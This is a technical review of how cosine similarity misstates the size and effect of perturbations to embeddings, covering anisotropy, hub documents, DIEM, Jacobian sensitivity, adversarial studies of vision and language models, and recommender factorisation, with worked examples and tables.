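This classifier withstands random noise at a cosine of 0.894 but fails under attack at 0.995. For the same norm, the attacker's perturbation moves the embedding √768 (about 28) times as far towards the decision boundary as typical random noise does, and this ratio grows with the number of dimensions. Testing robustness with random noise therefore doesn't show which cosine values are safe under attack.

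In practice, an attacker who controls only the input can't move the embedding wherever they like, and noise added to an input doesn't spread evenly across the embedding, because the encoder amplifies some directions more than others. Even so, noise is still a poor stand-in for an adversary.

### A shared component raises every score

Learned embeddings often cluster around a common direction instead of spreading evenly. Researchers call this anisotropy, and it changes what a high cosine means.

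Suppose every embedding in a space is the sum of a shared vector m of norm 3 and an individual part of norm 1, and that the individual parts of unrelated texts are at right angles to each other and to m. Two unrelated embeddings then have a dot product of 3² = 9, because only the shared part contributes to it. Each has norm √(9 + 1) = √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. Subtracting m from both reduces the cosine to 0.

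In this space, an attacker could replace a text with one on a different subject and still score 0.9. Even an embedding whose individual part points the opposite way scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Scores therefore range from 0.8 to 1. The raw score equals 0.9 + 0.1c, where c is the cosine after subtracting m, so even a raw score of 0.95 corresponds to a c of only 0.5.

Tessari and colleagues found in simulations that the cosine of random vectors settled at about 0.75 instead of 0 when they allowed only positive entries. Entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5. The cosine is close to the squared mean (0.25) divided by the average squared entry (1/3), which is 0.75 regardless of the number of dimensions.

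Papers define "isotropic" in different ways. Many measure anisotropy by the average cosine of unrelated pairs. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) instead calls a set of vectors isotropic if its dimensions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. This definition ignores the mean, so embeddings spread evenly around a large shared mean would come very close to satisfying it even if unrelated pairs had cosines of 0.9. A reader can't interpret a model's cosines from a claim that it is isotropic without knowing which measure the paper used.

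Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. One explanation is that training a language model to predict words of very uneven frequency pushes the embeddings of rare words in a common direction. But *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also reports anisotropy in transformers for images and audio, and in language models that build words from characters, which shouldn't be directly affected by word frequency, so word frequency can't be the only cause. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues propose that training itself amplifies a small set of directions. They estimated such directions from a model's activations during training and found that they accounted for more of the training updates than control directions did. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out a contribution from attention.

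Anisotropy need not harm the model. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* found that making representations less isotropic tended to improve results after fine-tuning, and the earlier *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questioned whether forcing representations to be more isotropic was useful at all. Anisotropy can still distort cosine similarity in a model that works well, because a later layer can cancel a constant component with its own constants but the cosine formula cannot. Subtracting the mean makes the scores easier to interpret, even if the model doesn't need it.

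Subtracting the mean isn't always right. If a search system ranks documents by raw cosine, an attack's effect on that system depends on the raw cosine, and a centred score would describe a different system.

### When a few dimensions determine the score

The shared component may lie almost entirely in one or two entries of the vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 that represent each word or word fragment with 768 numbers in every layer.

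A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and each term is that dimension's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimensions that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table shows the results for one late layer of each model.

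| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it | Variation explained without the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

The last two columns matter more than the averages. In BERT, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar. That would not happen if the dimension had the same large value for every word, because it would then raise all scores together without changing their order. For the older word embeddings word2vec and GloVe, removing a dimension made almost no difference, and random pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13.

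Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models depended on these dimensions. They set individual dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

When some dimensions dominate the cosine, it can understate or overstate a perturbation's effect on the model. A change confined to the other dimensions can alter the predictions while barely lowering the cosine, and a change in a dominant dimension can lower it a great deal without affecting the model's behavior.

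The dominant dimensions mostly reflected full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of words in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of words elsewhere. So an edit that moves a word away from the start of a text could lower that word's score for reasons largely unrelated to its meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test such edits.

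Their remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same weight. On four sets of human ratings of word similarity, this brought the cosines closer to the ratings in nearly every layer. The exceptions were the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied too much. Subtracting the mean is enough in the worked case, where m is constant, but not when a component varies from word to word.

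### Evidence from newer models

Some recent models look very different, at least at the input. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) computed the average cosine between entries of a language model's input table, which stores one fixed vector for each token (a word or word fragment).

| Model | Average cosine of token embeddings | Norm of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
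| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |

The three largest models have averages close to 0. Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high value to its small size and limited training. This is plausible, but the six models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that size is the cause.

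How anisotropic a model appears depends on the measure. Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B by far the most anisotropic of the larger models because its mean vector is so long, but its average cosine is lower than that of Gemma or Llama. This can happen when the individual parts are much longer than the mean, because the average cosine depends on their relative lengths. By the formula for the shared component, a mean of norm 22 produces an average cosine of 0.05 when the individual parts have a norm of about 96.

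Measuring the input table also reveals little about the layers above it. In Timkey and van Schijndel's data, XLNet's input table had an average cosine of 0.037, but by layer 11 the average was 0.981. Most work on perturbations uses hidden states or the finished embedding of a whole text, so those are the vectors to check. You cites research in which larger transformers were nearly isotropic, and concludes that anisotropy depends on architecture and training. But in 2026 Bernas and colleagues still describe transformer representations as often anisotropic. It is reasonable to conclude that anisotropy isn't universal, but that nobody can assume a new model is free of it without measuring.

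Another of Shravan's experiments shows how hard it is to interpret a cosine value on its own. He gave a 124-million-parameter language model with GPT-2's design 110 pairs of prompts that differed by a single-character typing error. The final hidden states of the two versions had an average cosine of 0.857, and the model's most likely next token changed in 52.7% of pairs. A cosine of 0.857 would mean near-identity in some spaces, but in the last layer of the original GPT-2 it would be slightly below the average for two random words.

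### Hubs

Even when the average score is reasonable, a few vectors may score highly with almost every other vector. These vectors are called hubs, and the tendency of a space to produce them is called hubness. Hubs are identified by counting how many queries have each vector among their k nearest neighbours. If a search engine returns 10 of its 100,000 documents for each of 10,000 queries, the average document appears once. A hub might appear hundreds of times, whether or not it is relevant.

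A shared component can create hubs. Suppose we add a document whose individual part has norm 0.5 to the earlier space, where m has norm 3 and the other individual parts have norm 1. The new document's norm is √9.25, or about 3.04, so its cosine with an unrelated query is 9/(√10 × 3.04) = 0.936. Every other unrelated document scores 0.9, so the new document ranks above all of them for every query because it lies closer to the common direction. It also ranks above a document that is related to the query, with a cosine of 0.3 after centring, because that document scores only 0.93.

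A small advantage like this is decisive in high dimensions. If the individual parts point in random directions in 768 dimensions, cosine scores between unrelated embeddings vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.0036, so the hub's lead of 0.036 is ten standard deviations.

The cosine between a document's original and perturbed embeddings doesn't reveal whether the document has become a hub. If an attacker halves the individual part of an ordinary document's embedding, the document becomes a hub, but the new embedding has a cosine of 0.988 with the old one, which is almost no change by most standards. This gives attackers of search systems an obvious target. Hubness also affects retrieval tests like the one in *CDAE*, because a hub can rank first, ahead of the original, even when the perturbed sentence has barely moved.

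In this example, subtracting m removes the hub's advantage entirely. Other hubs can remain after centring, such as those close to a large cluster of queries. Bogolin and colleagues developed a correction called QB-Norm (described by You) for searches across media, such as finding a video from a caption. It adjusts each cosine according to how the same item scores against a sample of background queries, so an item that scores highly with everything loses its advantage.

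### The Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric

Tessari and colleagues conclude from their simulations that researchers should replace cosine with a measure whose scale doesn't depend on dimension. They start from the Euclidean distance between vectors that nobody has normalised. For random vectors the average distance grows with the number of dimensions n, but its variance stays almost constant. Their Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric, or DIEM, removes the growing average:

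DIEM = (R/σ²) × (‖a − b‖ − E)

Here R is the range of an entry's possible values, E is the expected distance between two random vectors, and σ² is the variance of that distance. If the entries are independent and equally likely to take any value in the range, E is approximately R√(n/6). Random pairs score 0 on average, and similar pairs have negative scores. The distribution of scores for random vectors is practically the same at every dimension from about seven upwards, so standard statistical tests can be used. This result is sound for random vectors, and the simulations support it.

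It is unclear whether DIEM helps with learned embeddings. Within one embedding space, R, σ² and E are constants, so DIEM is the Euclidean distance multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, and it ranks every set of pairs exactly as Euclidean distance does. Both measures respond to changes in vector length. Tessari and colleagues say that DIEM is unsuitable for normalised vectors, which excludes the embeddings that several major providers supply. They also note that its minimum and maximum still depend on n.

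DIEM's remaining advantage would be that it allows comparison between spaces of different dimension, but this requires the random vectors to resemble real embeddings. The case study suggests that they don't. Tessari and colleagues embedded the sentences of the STS-B benchmark with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder with 384 dimensions. They compared the benchmark's 8,628 pairs, many of which are similar in meaning, and then about 74 million combinations of sentences, most of which are unrelated. The most common cosine fell from about 0.8 to 0, while the most common DIEM score rose from about −120 to −100.

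Cosine similarity separates related from unrelated sentences clearly, since the score drops from 0.8 to 0. The DIEM paper considers this drop a strong limitation because unrelated sentences then look like random vectors, but that is how unrelated sentences should score. DIEM's own reference point fails here. Random pairs are supposed to score 0, but unrelated sentences scored −100 because the entries of real embeddings don't fill their range evenly. A statistical test that distinguishes −100 from 0 detects this unevenness, not whether the sentences are related.

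The vectors in the case study may all have the same length, although Tessari and colleagues say that they did not normalise the embeddings. By the formula, scores of −120 and −100 correspond to distances of roughly 1.0R and 2.2R, a ratio of about 2.2. Vectors of equal length with cosines of 0.8 and 0 would have distances in the same ratio, √2/√0.4, or 2.24. This is only a consistency check, because the scores are approximate readings from histograms, but it suggests that both histograms contain much the same information on different scales. The case study also doesn't compare either measure with STS-B's human ratings, which would be the natural way to find out which one works better.

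Raw cosines from spaces of different dimension aren't comparable, but correcting for this doesn't require a new metric. For evenly spread embeddings in d dimensions, multiplying the cosine by √d expresses it in standard deviations of the cosine between random pairs. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 3.0 at 100 dimensions and 8.3 at 768. For learned embeddings, the mean and standard deviation have to be measured from the cosines of unrelated pairs.

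## Do perturbations with the same cosine similarity have the same effect on a model?

Perturbations with the same cosine similarity can have very different effects on a model. One may change a classification while another of the same size and angle does not, because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### What the linearity objection gets right

The cosine similarity formula applies to any two vectors, whatever kind of model produced them. It is therefore a mistake to criticize the formula, as people sometimes do, for being a linear measure when neural networks are non-linear.

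Using cosine similarity as a proxy for a perturbation's effect assumes that changing an embedding's angle by the same amount has the same effect in every direction and from every starting point. Even a linear classifier can violate this assumption. Suppose an embedding is e = (10, 1, 0) and the classifier uses only the sign of the second coordinate, so e belongs to the positive class.

| Change | New embedding | Cosine | Relative size r | Class |
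|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2, 0) | (10, −1, 0) | 0.980 | 0.199 | negative |
| (0, 0, 2) | (10, 1, 2) | 0.981 | 0.199 | positive |
| (0, 2, 0) | (10, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 0.199 | positive |
| (0, 0, 1000) | (10, 1, 1000) | 0.010 | 99.5 | positive |

Only the change (0, −2, 0) flips the class. The small differences between the cosines in the top three rows don't explain this, since adding (0, 0, 2.03) would also give a cosine of 0.980 without changing the class. Relative size doesn't distinguish those rows either, so switching to Euclidean distance wouldn't help. In the last row, a very large change brings the cosine almost to zero but has no effect on the classifier's output.

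The effect also depends on the starting point. The change (0, −2, 0) turns e by about 11 degrees. The same turn from (10, 5, 0) would leave the second coordinate positive.

Perturbations with the same cosine similarity can have different effects because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. This is also true of linear models, so non-linearity is not the cause, contrary to the linearity objection. Non-linearity does make the problem worse, because the sensitive directions then vary from one embedding to the next.

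### Measuring sensitivity with the Jacobian

The standard way to describe a model's local sensitivity is the Jacobian J of its task head. This matrix has one row per output and one column per embedding coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that coordinate. A small change d in the embedding moves the outputs by about Jd, which has squared length dᵀJᵀJd, where ᵀ marks a transpose. In the example, the output is the second coordinate, so J = (0, 1, 0). The squared length is 4 for d = (0, −2, 0) and 0 for d = (0, 0, 2).

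Cosine similarity has a similar form for small changes, which makes its hidden assumption explicit. If u is the unit vector along e and I is the identity matrix, then

1 − cos ≈ dᵀ(I − uuᵀ)d / (2‖e‖²).

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the radial part of d and weights all directions perpendicular to u equally. Cosine similarity therefore measures local effect correctly only if JᵀJ is proportional to I − uuᵀ, meaning that the head's output doesn't depend on the embedding's length and changes equally in every perpendicular direction. A classifier with few classes can't meet this condition. With ten outputs and 768-dimensional embeddings, J has only ten rows, so at least 758 independent directions have no first-order effect on the outputs.

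Researchers call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it carries distances between outputs back to the inputs that produced them. According to *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), if random noise blurs a representation equally in all directions, JᵀJ determines how well an observer can distinguish an input from a slightly altered copy. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses a version weighted by the effect on predicted probabilities, warns that the result measures sensitivity, not distance. It can be small for a large displacement, as in the last row of the table. Software can compute it without storing the full matrix by multiplying J by one direction at a time.

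Mild distortions in each layer of a transformer also multiply with depth, because the metric at one layer is AᵀGA, where G is the metric at the next layer and A is the Jacobian of the step between them (derived in *FishBack*, 2026). If each of 20 layers stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%, the model ends up about 55 times as sensitive to the stretched direction as to the shrunken one. Two perturbations of an early layer could therefore have identical cosine similarities and differ by that factor in their effect on the output.

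### Where the local measure fails

The value dᵀJᵀJd is the same for d and −d, and it does not depend on where the decision boundary is. It equals 4 for both (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), although the first moves the embedding away from the boundary. Predicting a change of class also requires the margin (the current class's lead over the other classes) and the signed change in the score.

Curvature is the other limit, since J describes the model only at e. Suppose a head outputs the amount by which the third coordinate exceeds 1, and zero if it doesn't. At (10, 1, 0) its derivative is zero, so J predicts no effect from adding (0, 0, 2), but the output rises from 0 to 1. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) measures such departures from the first-order approximation in image encoders. It also describes earlier work on adversarial training that penalised the largest such departure of the loss within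 a given distance of the input.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* that the approximation worked poorly in a large language model. They gave Qwen3-32B 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and six rewrites of each that should have had the same answer. The model answered 399 of the originals correctly but failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions. For each rewrite, the researchers measured how the hidden state halfway through the model shifted, then used the gradient there to estimate whether the correct answer would still score highest.

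The first-order estimate of each rewrite's effect on the answer predicted almost no failures outright. When used to rank rewrites by risk, it had an AUROC of 0.683, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success (guessing gives 0.5). The model's margin on the original question, which measures how secure the answer was, was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.869. This margin contains no information about the rewrite. Adding the size of the shift and its growth by the final layer raised the AUROC to 0.907.

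This test covers one layer and one position in the text, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that gradients are uninformative in general. But the result is a good reason not to assume that replacing cosine similarity with a Jacobian score solves the problem.

### The same cosine in a language model

The toy classifier shows that perturbations with the same cosine similarity can have different effects, and another experiment by Hu and colleagues shows this in Qwen3-32B. They used rewrites of 250 questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, and presented the answer options in four orders. In 37 cases, the model answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly.

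In each of these cases they altered the output of one attention component, at layer 54 of 64, while the model processed the rewrite. They moved this output towards the component's output on the original. For comparison, they also tried random directions and directions taken from other questions with the same correct letter. All the changes had the same size and produced vectors of the same norm. The cosine similarity between the output before and after the change was therefore also the same, because the starting norm, the size of the change and the resulting norm are the sides of a triangle, which determine its angles.

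| Direction of the change | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Towards the original question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

Unsurprisingly, the direction towards the original worked best, since it came from a run that gave the right answer. But neither cosine similarity nor Euclidean distance could have distinguished between these changes.

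The evidence is limited, since the 37 cases come from only 23 questions. An earlier version of the intervention showed no clear benefit across a whole set of questions, and the researchers then revised the rule and tested it on new questions. They also recomputed the direction for each order of the answers. Of the 32 rewrites involved, 28 failed under only one order and none failed under all four, so there was no sign of a fixed direction that always causes errors. A table of "dangerous directions" compiled from some inputs might therefore be of little use for others.

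### Why scores don't add up over several steps

Many attacks proceed in small steps, and the total loss of cosine similarity can be much larger than the sum of the losses at each step. Two successive turns of 20 degrees in the same plane and direction each have a cosine similarity of 0.940, but together they make a turn of 40 degrees, which has a similarity of 0.766. The loss, 1 − cos, is about 0.060 for each step and 0.234 for the whole turn, almost twice the sum. The discrepancy grows with smaller steps. For ten turns of 2 degrees, the losses add up to about 0.006, but the loss for the full turn of 20 degrees is 0.060.

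This happens because 1 − cos grows roughly with the square of a small angle. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) proves that any dissimilarity that starts at zero and curves upwards as the angle grows violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The angle itself satisfies the triangle inequality. Two turns of 20 degrees add up to at most 40 degrees, and may add up to less if they lie in different planes.

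This allows a bound on the cosine after two steps. If the steps have cosines c₁ and c₂ and their angles sum to at most 180 degrees, the overall cosine is at least

c₁c₂ − √(1 − c₁²) √(1 − c₂²).

After two steps that each have a cosine similarity of 0.940, the overall similarity can be as low as 0.766. It is 0.883 if the second turn is at right angles to the first, and 1 if the second turn reverses the first. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) introduces an inequality for cosine so that search engines can skip candidates without computing every score.

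A filter that compares each version of an input only with the previous one is therefore easy to defeat. Suppose the filter requires a cosine of at least 0.93. An attacker who can turn the embedding by 20 degrees at a time passes every check, and five steps in the same plane can put the embedding 100 degrees from the original, with a cosine of −0.17. The filter should compare each version with the original.

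Equal drops in cosine similarity don't correspond to equal changes in angle. A drop from 1 to 0.94 and a drop from 0.94 to 0.77 each represent a 20-degree increase in the angle from the original embedding. The second drop is nearly three times as large because the cosine function is steeper at those angles, so its size doesn't show that the perturbation affects the model that much more strongly.

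### Learned and random distortions of image features

Zhao and colleagues, who rejected cosine as a measure of distortion strength, also tested whether distortions of equal strength do equal harm. They reversed the goal of an attack by training a small network to distort the features inside a vision model as much as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. They compared these distortions with Gaussian noise of the same relative size in six ImageNet classifiers and in several models that detect or outline objects. In every model and task, performance was higher with the learned distortions than with the noise.

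The detailed figures come from an application to compression, in which the system rounds each feature to a multiple of a step size. Coarser steps compress the data more but add more error. The learned network chose which locations in the image got coarse steps. For comparison, the researchers randomly shuffled the same step sizes among the locations. The table gives percentages, and the noise level is the intended standard deviation of the rounding error.

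| Model and task | Noise level | Steps placed by the network | Same steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S, classification accuracy | 1.6 | 82.4 | 78.5 |
| Swin-S, classification accuracy | 2.4 | 81.0 | 58.3 |
| Swin-B, classification accuracy | 1.6 | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| Swin-B, classification accuracy | 2.4 | 69.9 | 33.4 |
| PVTv2-b3, object detection (mAP) | 2.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| PVTv2-b3, object detection (mAP) | 10.0 | 45.4 | 25.6 |

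At the higher noise level, Swin-B lost more than half its remaining accuracy when the placement of the coarse steps was shuffled. This comparison probably overstates the effect of placement, because the noise levels are equal only in theory. The calculation behind them assumes that a coarse step always causes a large error, but rounding a feature close to zero with a coarse step gives zero, so the error is no larger than the feature itself. The network's rule favours coarse steps where features are small, so it may have produced less actual noise than the shuffled version.

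In the same work, Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against cosine similarity instead of relative size. The curves for learned and Gaussian distortions then nearly coincided over most of the range, at least for ResNet-50 and the Swin models. At face value, this means that distortions with the same cosine similarity had nearly the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues regard this as a weakness of cosine. Accuracy levelled off once the cosine rose above a small threshold, so most of the scale covered harmless distortions and all the interesting differences fell in a narrow band. This explanation must be right if both kinds of distortion are at right angles to the features, because the relative size then determines the cosine, and a change of axis can squeeze a gap between the curves but can't remove it. For example, relative sizes from 4 to 8 correspond to cosines from 0.24 to 0.12. But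 if the learned distortions partly lengthen the features, they have higher cosines than Gaussian noise of the same size, and cosine may really be a better predictor than relative size. The plots don't show which explanation is correct.

In either case, the agreement is between random noise and distortions chosen to be harmless. It may not hold for perturbations chosen to do damage, which in high-dimensional spaces can succeed at a much higher cosine similarity than random noise can.

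### How attacked images diverge from layer to layer

An older study, *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024), used real attacks and followed the attacked images through five convolutional networks, including VGG-11 and ResNet50. Every attack had a target, such as making the network classify a garbage truck as a banana. Two methods, BIM and PGD, repeatedly adjust all pixels within a fixed limit. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that achieves the goal, and a patch attack alters only one region of the image.

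The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the activations of clean and attacked images at four depths. It fell with depth for every attack and network, and fell faster in the later layers. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it approached 0.2 for BIM and PGD but stayed higher for C&W. The patch attack resembled BIM and PGD in the early layers but ended at about the same level as C&W.

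Those cosines are hard to read as a ranking of the attacks without knowing how often each attack succeeded. Mikriukov and colleagues report the networks' average confidence in the target class instead of success rates. This confidence was close to 1 for BIM and PGD and lower for C&W. The higher cosines of C&W could therefore mean that it succeeded while disturbing the activations less, as its designers intended, or that some attempts failed and left the activations nearly unchanged. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of attempts, with a cosine of 0.4, and fails in the rest, with a cosine of 0.9. Its average cosine is 0.6, the same as for an attack that always succeeds with a cosine of 0.6. Comparing only the successful attempts would avoid this confusion.

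The value of 0.2 also needs to be compared with the similarity between clean images. If clean pictures of a garbage truck and a banana typically have a cosine similarity of 0.2 in that layer, the attack has moved the image about as far as changing its subject would.

The study's results on direction are more informative than its cosine values. The researchers split the change that the attack caused in a late layer into three main directions and applied the part along each one separately. One or two of these parts usually raised the confidence in the target class, as the full attack did, though more slowly. Another usually raised the confidence in the original class. A single adversarial perturbation thus contained parts with opposing effects. The parts differed in size, so this isn't a comparison at equal cosine similarity, but it is consistent with a model that responds very differently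 to different directions.

Attacks with the same target also tended to share directions, even when they used different methods or started from different classes. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether one direction keeps working in a language model when the order of the answers changes, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this. Attacks that push many images towards "banana" also have a common goal, which ordinary rewrites of exam questions don't.

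Later work on language models finds a similarly loose connection between internal change and output. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) corrupts the text given to GPT-2 and finds that substituted characters and keyboard typos reduce similarity inside the model the most, but the typos disturb the output less than the substituted characters do. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a whole set of inputs relate to one another before and after the change. Corrupted spelling can also change how the model splits words into tokens, which makes the internal comparison less reliable.

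*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models trained on clean and noisy data, notes that if training only rotated the whole representation space, CKA would stay near 1 however far the cosine similarity fell. A low cosine similarity between two models' representations may therefore reflect a harmless difference in coordinates. A low cosine similarity between one model's original and perturbed embeddings can't be explained this way, because the task head doesn't rotate with the embeddings.

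### When cosine did predict the outcome

The clearest evidence that cosine can predict an outcome comes from the noise test of *OSNIP*, the privacy defence for prompts. Two attacks recovered less as the cosine fell, and almost nothing once it was below 0.3, although neither attack used cosine. One ranked every token in the vocabulary by its Euclidean distance from the disguised embedding. The other rebuilt the prompt one token at a time, choosing the token whose hidden state had the smallest sum of absolute differences from the disguised one.

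*OSNIP* concludes that a low cosine protects privacy whichever distance an attacker uses. A close connection between cosine and privacy is expected for the attack by Euclidean distance, because *OSNIP* rescales its disguised embeddings to their original length, and the cosine determines the distance between two vectors of equal length. The broader conclusion conflicts with other results in the paper.

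One test on Qwen3-32B used a version of the defence without the user's secret key. Against this same defence, an attacker using a fixed method recovered 0.01% of the text, while an attacker who knew the disguising network and adapted to it recovered 100%. In the full version, the adaptive attacker recovered everything with the right key and nothing with the wrong one. In this test, a low cosine similarity did not protect the prompt without a secret key.

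The token-by-token attack also recovered 13% to 50% of all tokens from the full version, depending on the model and layer. Most of these were common words such as "the", but without them the share was still 5% to 18%. This attack used hidden states after the input layer, and low cosine similarity at the input doesn't guarantee low similarity in later layers.

*OSNIP* also shows that a low cosine needn't disturb a model. Its disguising network is trained to produce a cosine close to zero while leaving the output unchanged. Across ten benchmarks, Qwen3-32B had an average accuracy of 74.8% with disguised embeddings and 74.7% with ordinary ones. A separate test in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct compared the learned disguise with random noise of the same size. Both gave low cosines at the input, but the hidden states returned towards their undisturbed values in deeper layers with the learned disguise,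 while the random noise degraded them permanently. This test used a single prompt, but the benchmark results are consistent with its result.

The paper gives a simple argument for why such large but harmless changes can exist. In d dimensions, the share of directions whose cosine with a given embedding exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−(d − 2)ε²/2). For ε = 0.1 and 3,000 dimensions, this is less than one in a million. If a larger share of directions leaves the output almost unchanged, some of them must be nearly perpendicular to the original embedding. The paper assumes that enough harmless directions exist, and the accuracy figures are the evidence that the network found some.

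### Why a correlation may not carry over to other attacks

The correlation in *OSNIP*'s noise test is real, but it comes from one family of perturbations, in which the cosine falls only because the noise grows. The harm at a given cosine depends on the perturbation's direction, which differs between families.

The classifier from the start of this section gives an example. The embedding is again e = (10, 1, 0), and the sign of the second coordinate determines the class. Perturbations in family A go along (0, −1, 0), straight towards the boundary, while those in family B go along (0, −0.1, 0.995), mostly parallel to it. In both families, larger perturbations have lower cosines and bring the embedding closer to a change of class, so within either family alone, cosine and the classifier's score have a perfect rank correlation.

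| Family | Size at which e reaches the boundary | Cosine at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.995 |
| B | 10 | 0.705 |

A perturbation from family A changes the class at a cosine of 0.98, while one from family B leaves it unchanged even at the much lower cosine of 0.78. A researcher who had tested only family B might wrongly conclude that any perturbation with a cosine above 0.71 is safe.

Liu and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between cosine similarity and accuracy on photographs with ordinary edits, but this relation does not necessarily hold for attacks.

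To show that a measure predicts harm more generally, researchers have to test it on kinds of perturbation that they didn't use to fit it. Hu and colleagues fitted a predictor that combined the model's margin on the original question with the size of the internal shift and its growth between two late layers, then tested it on types of rewrite and questions that they had left out of the fit. It predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B. They had chosen the layers using the same collection of questions, which may have inflated these scores, and none of the rewrites came from an attacker searching for failures. But the results suggest that a measure of internal change transfers better when combined with the margin, which a cosine score leaves out.

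## How much does the score depend on the encoder that computes it?

Two encoders can give the same perturbation very different cosine scores, even when they belong to models that make identical predictions. For some models, the score depends on arbitrary details of training. For others, it is well defined, but its scale differs between encoders. A threshold or a ranking of attacks from one encoder may therefore not hold for another.

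### Identical predictions, different cosines

The clearest proof comes from recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. The data form a table X with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed.

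Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength:

- the product penalty, λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- the separate penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Doubling one column of B and halving the same column of A changes neither the predictions nor the product penalty, because the two factors cancel in ABᵀ. Training with the product penalty therefore doesn't determine the scaling. The separate penalty does change, because it penalises the user and item embeddings individually, and only one balance between them minimises it. All the embeddings can still be rotated together under the separate penalty, but that leaves every cosine unchanged.

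Suppose a model represents two items as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users as (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2 for the first user, and 2 and 4 for the second. Stretching the first coordinate of both items and shrinking the first coordinate of both users by the same factor leaves these scores unchanged but changes the cosine similarity between the items.

| Stretch | Item vectors | User vectors | Cosine between the items | Separate penalty (λ = 1) |
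|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 | 24 |
| 1.73 | (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | 0.50 | 16 |
| 2 | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 0.60 | 16.5 |
| 10 | (10, 1), (10, −1) | (0.3, 1), (0.3, −1) | 0.98 | 204.2 |

All four versions predict identical scores. If an attacker replaced one item's embedding with the other's, a user's predicted score would fall from 4 to 2 in every version. But the cosine similarity between the original and replacement embeddings would be 0 in the unstretched version and 0.98 in the most stretched one.

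The separate penalty is lowest at a stretch of √3, or about 1.73, which sets the cosine at 0.5. This value is unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of similarity in meaning. The product penalty is equivalent to training on inputs with randomly deleted entries, and earlier work found that models trained with it predicted unseen data better than those trained with the separate penalty. But when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one rescaling permitted under the product penalty makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

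Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of similarity in meaning, so they simulated data in which they knew the true clusters. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters and generated 20,000 users with preferences among the clusters. They then trained 50-dimensional embeddings and compared the cosines between items with the true clusters. Three moderate rescalings of the solution with the product penalty gave very different patterns of similarity, and the solution with the separate penalty gave another. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, so the simulation shows that the cosines vary but doesn't measure which version recovers the clusters best.

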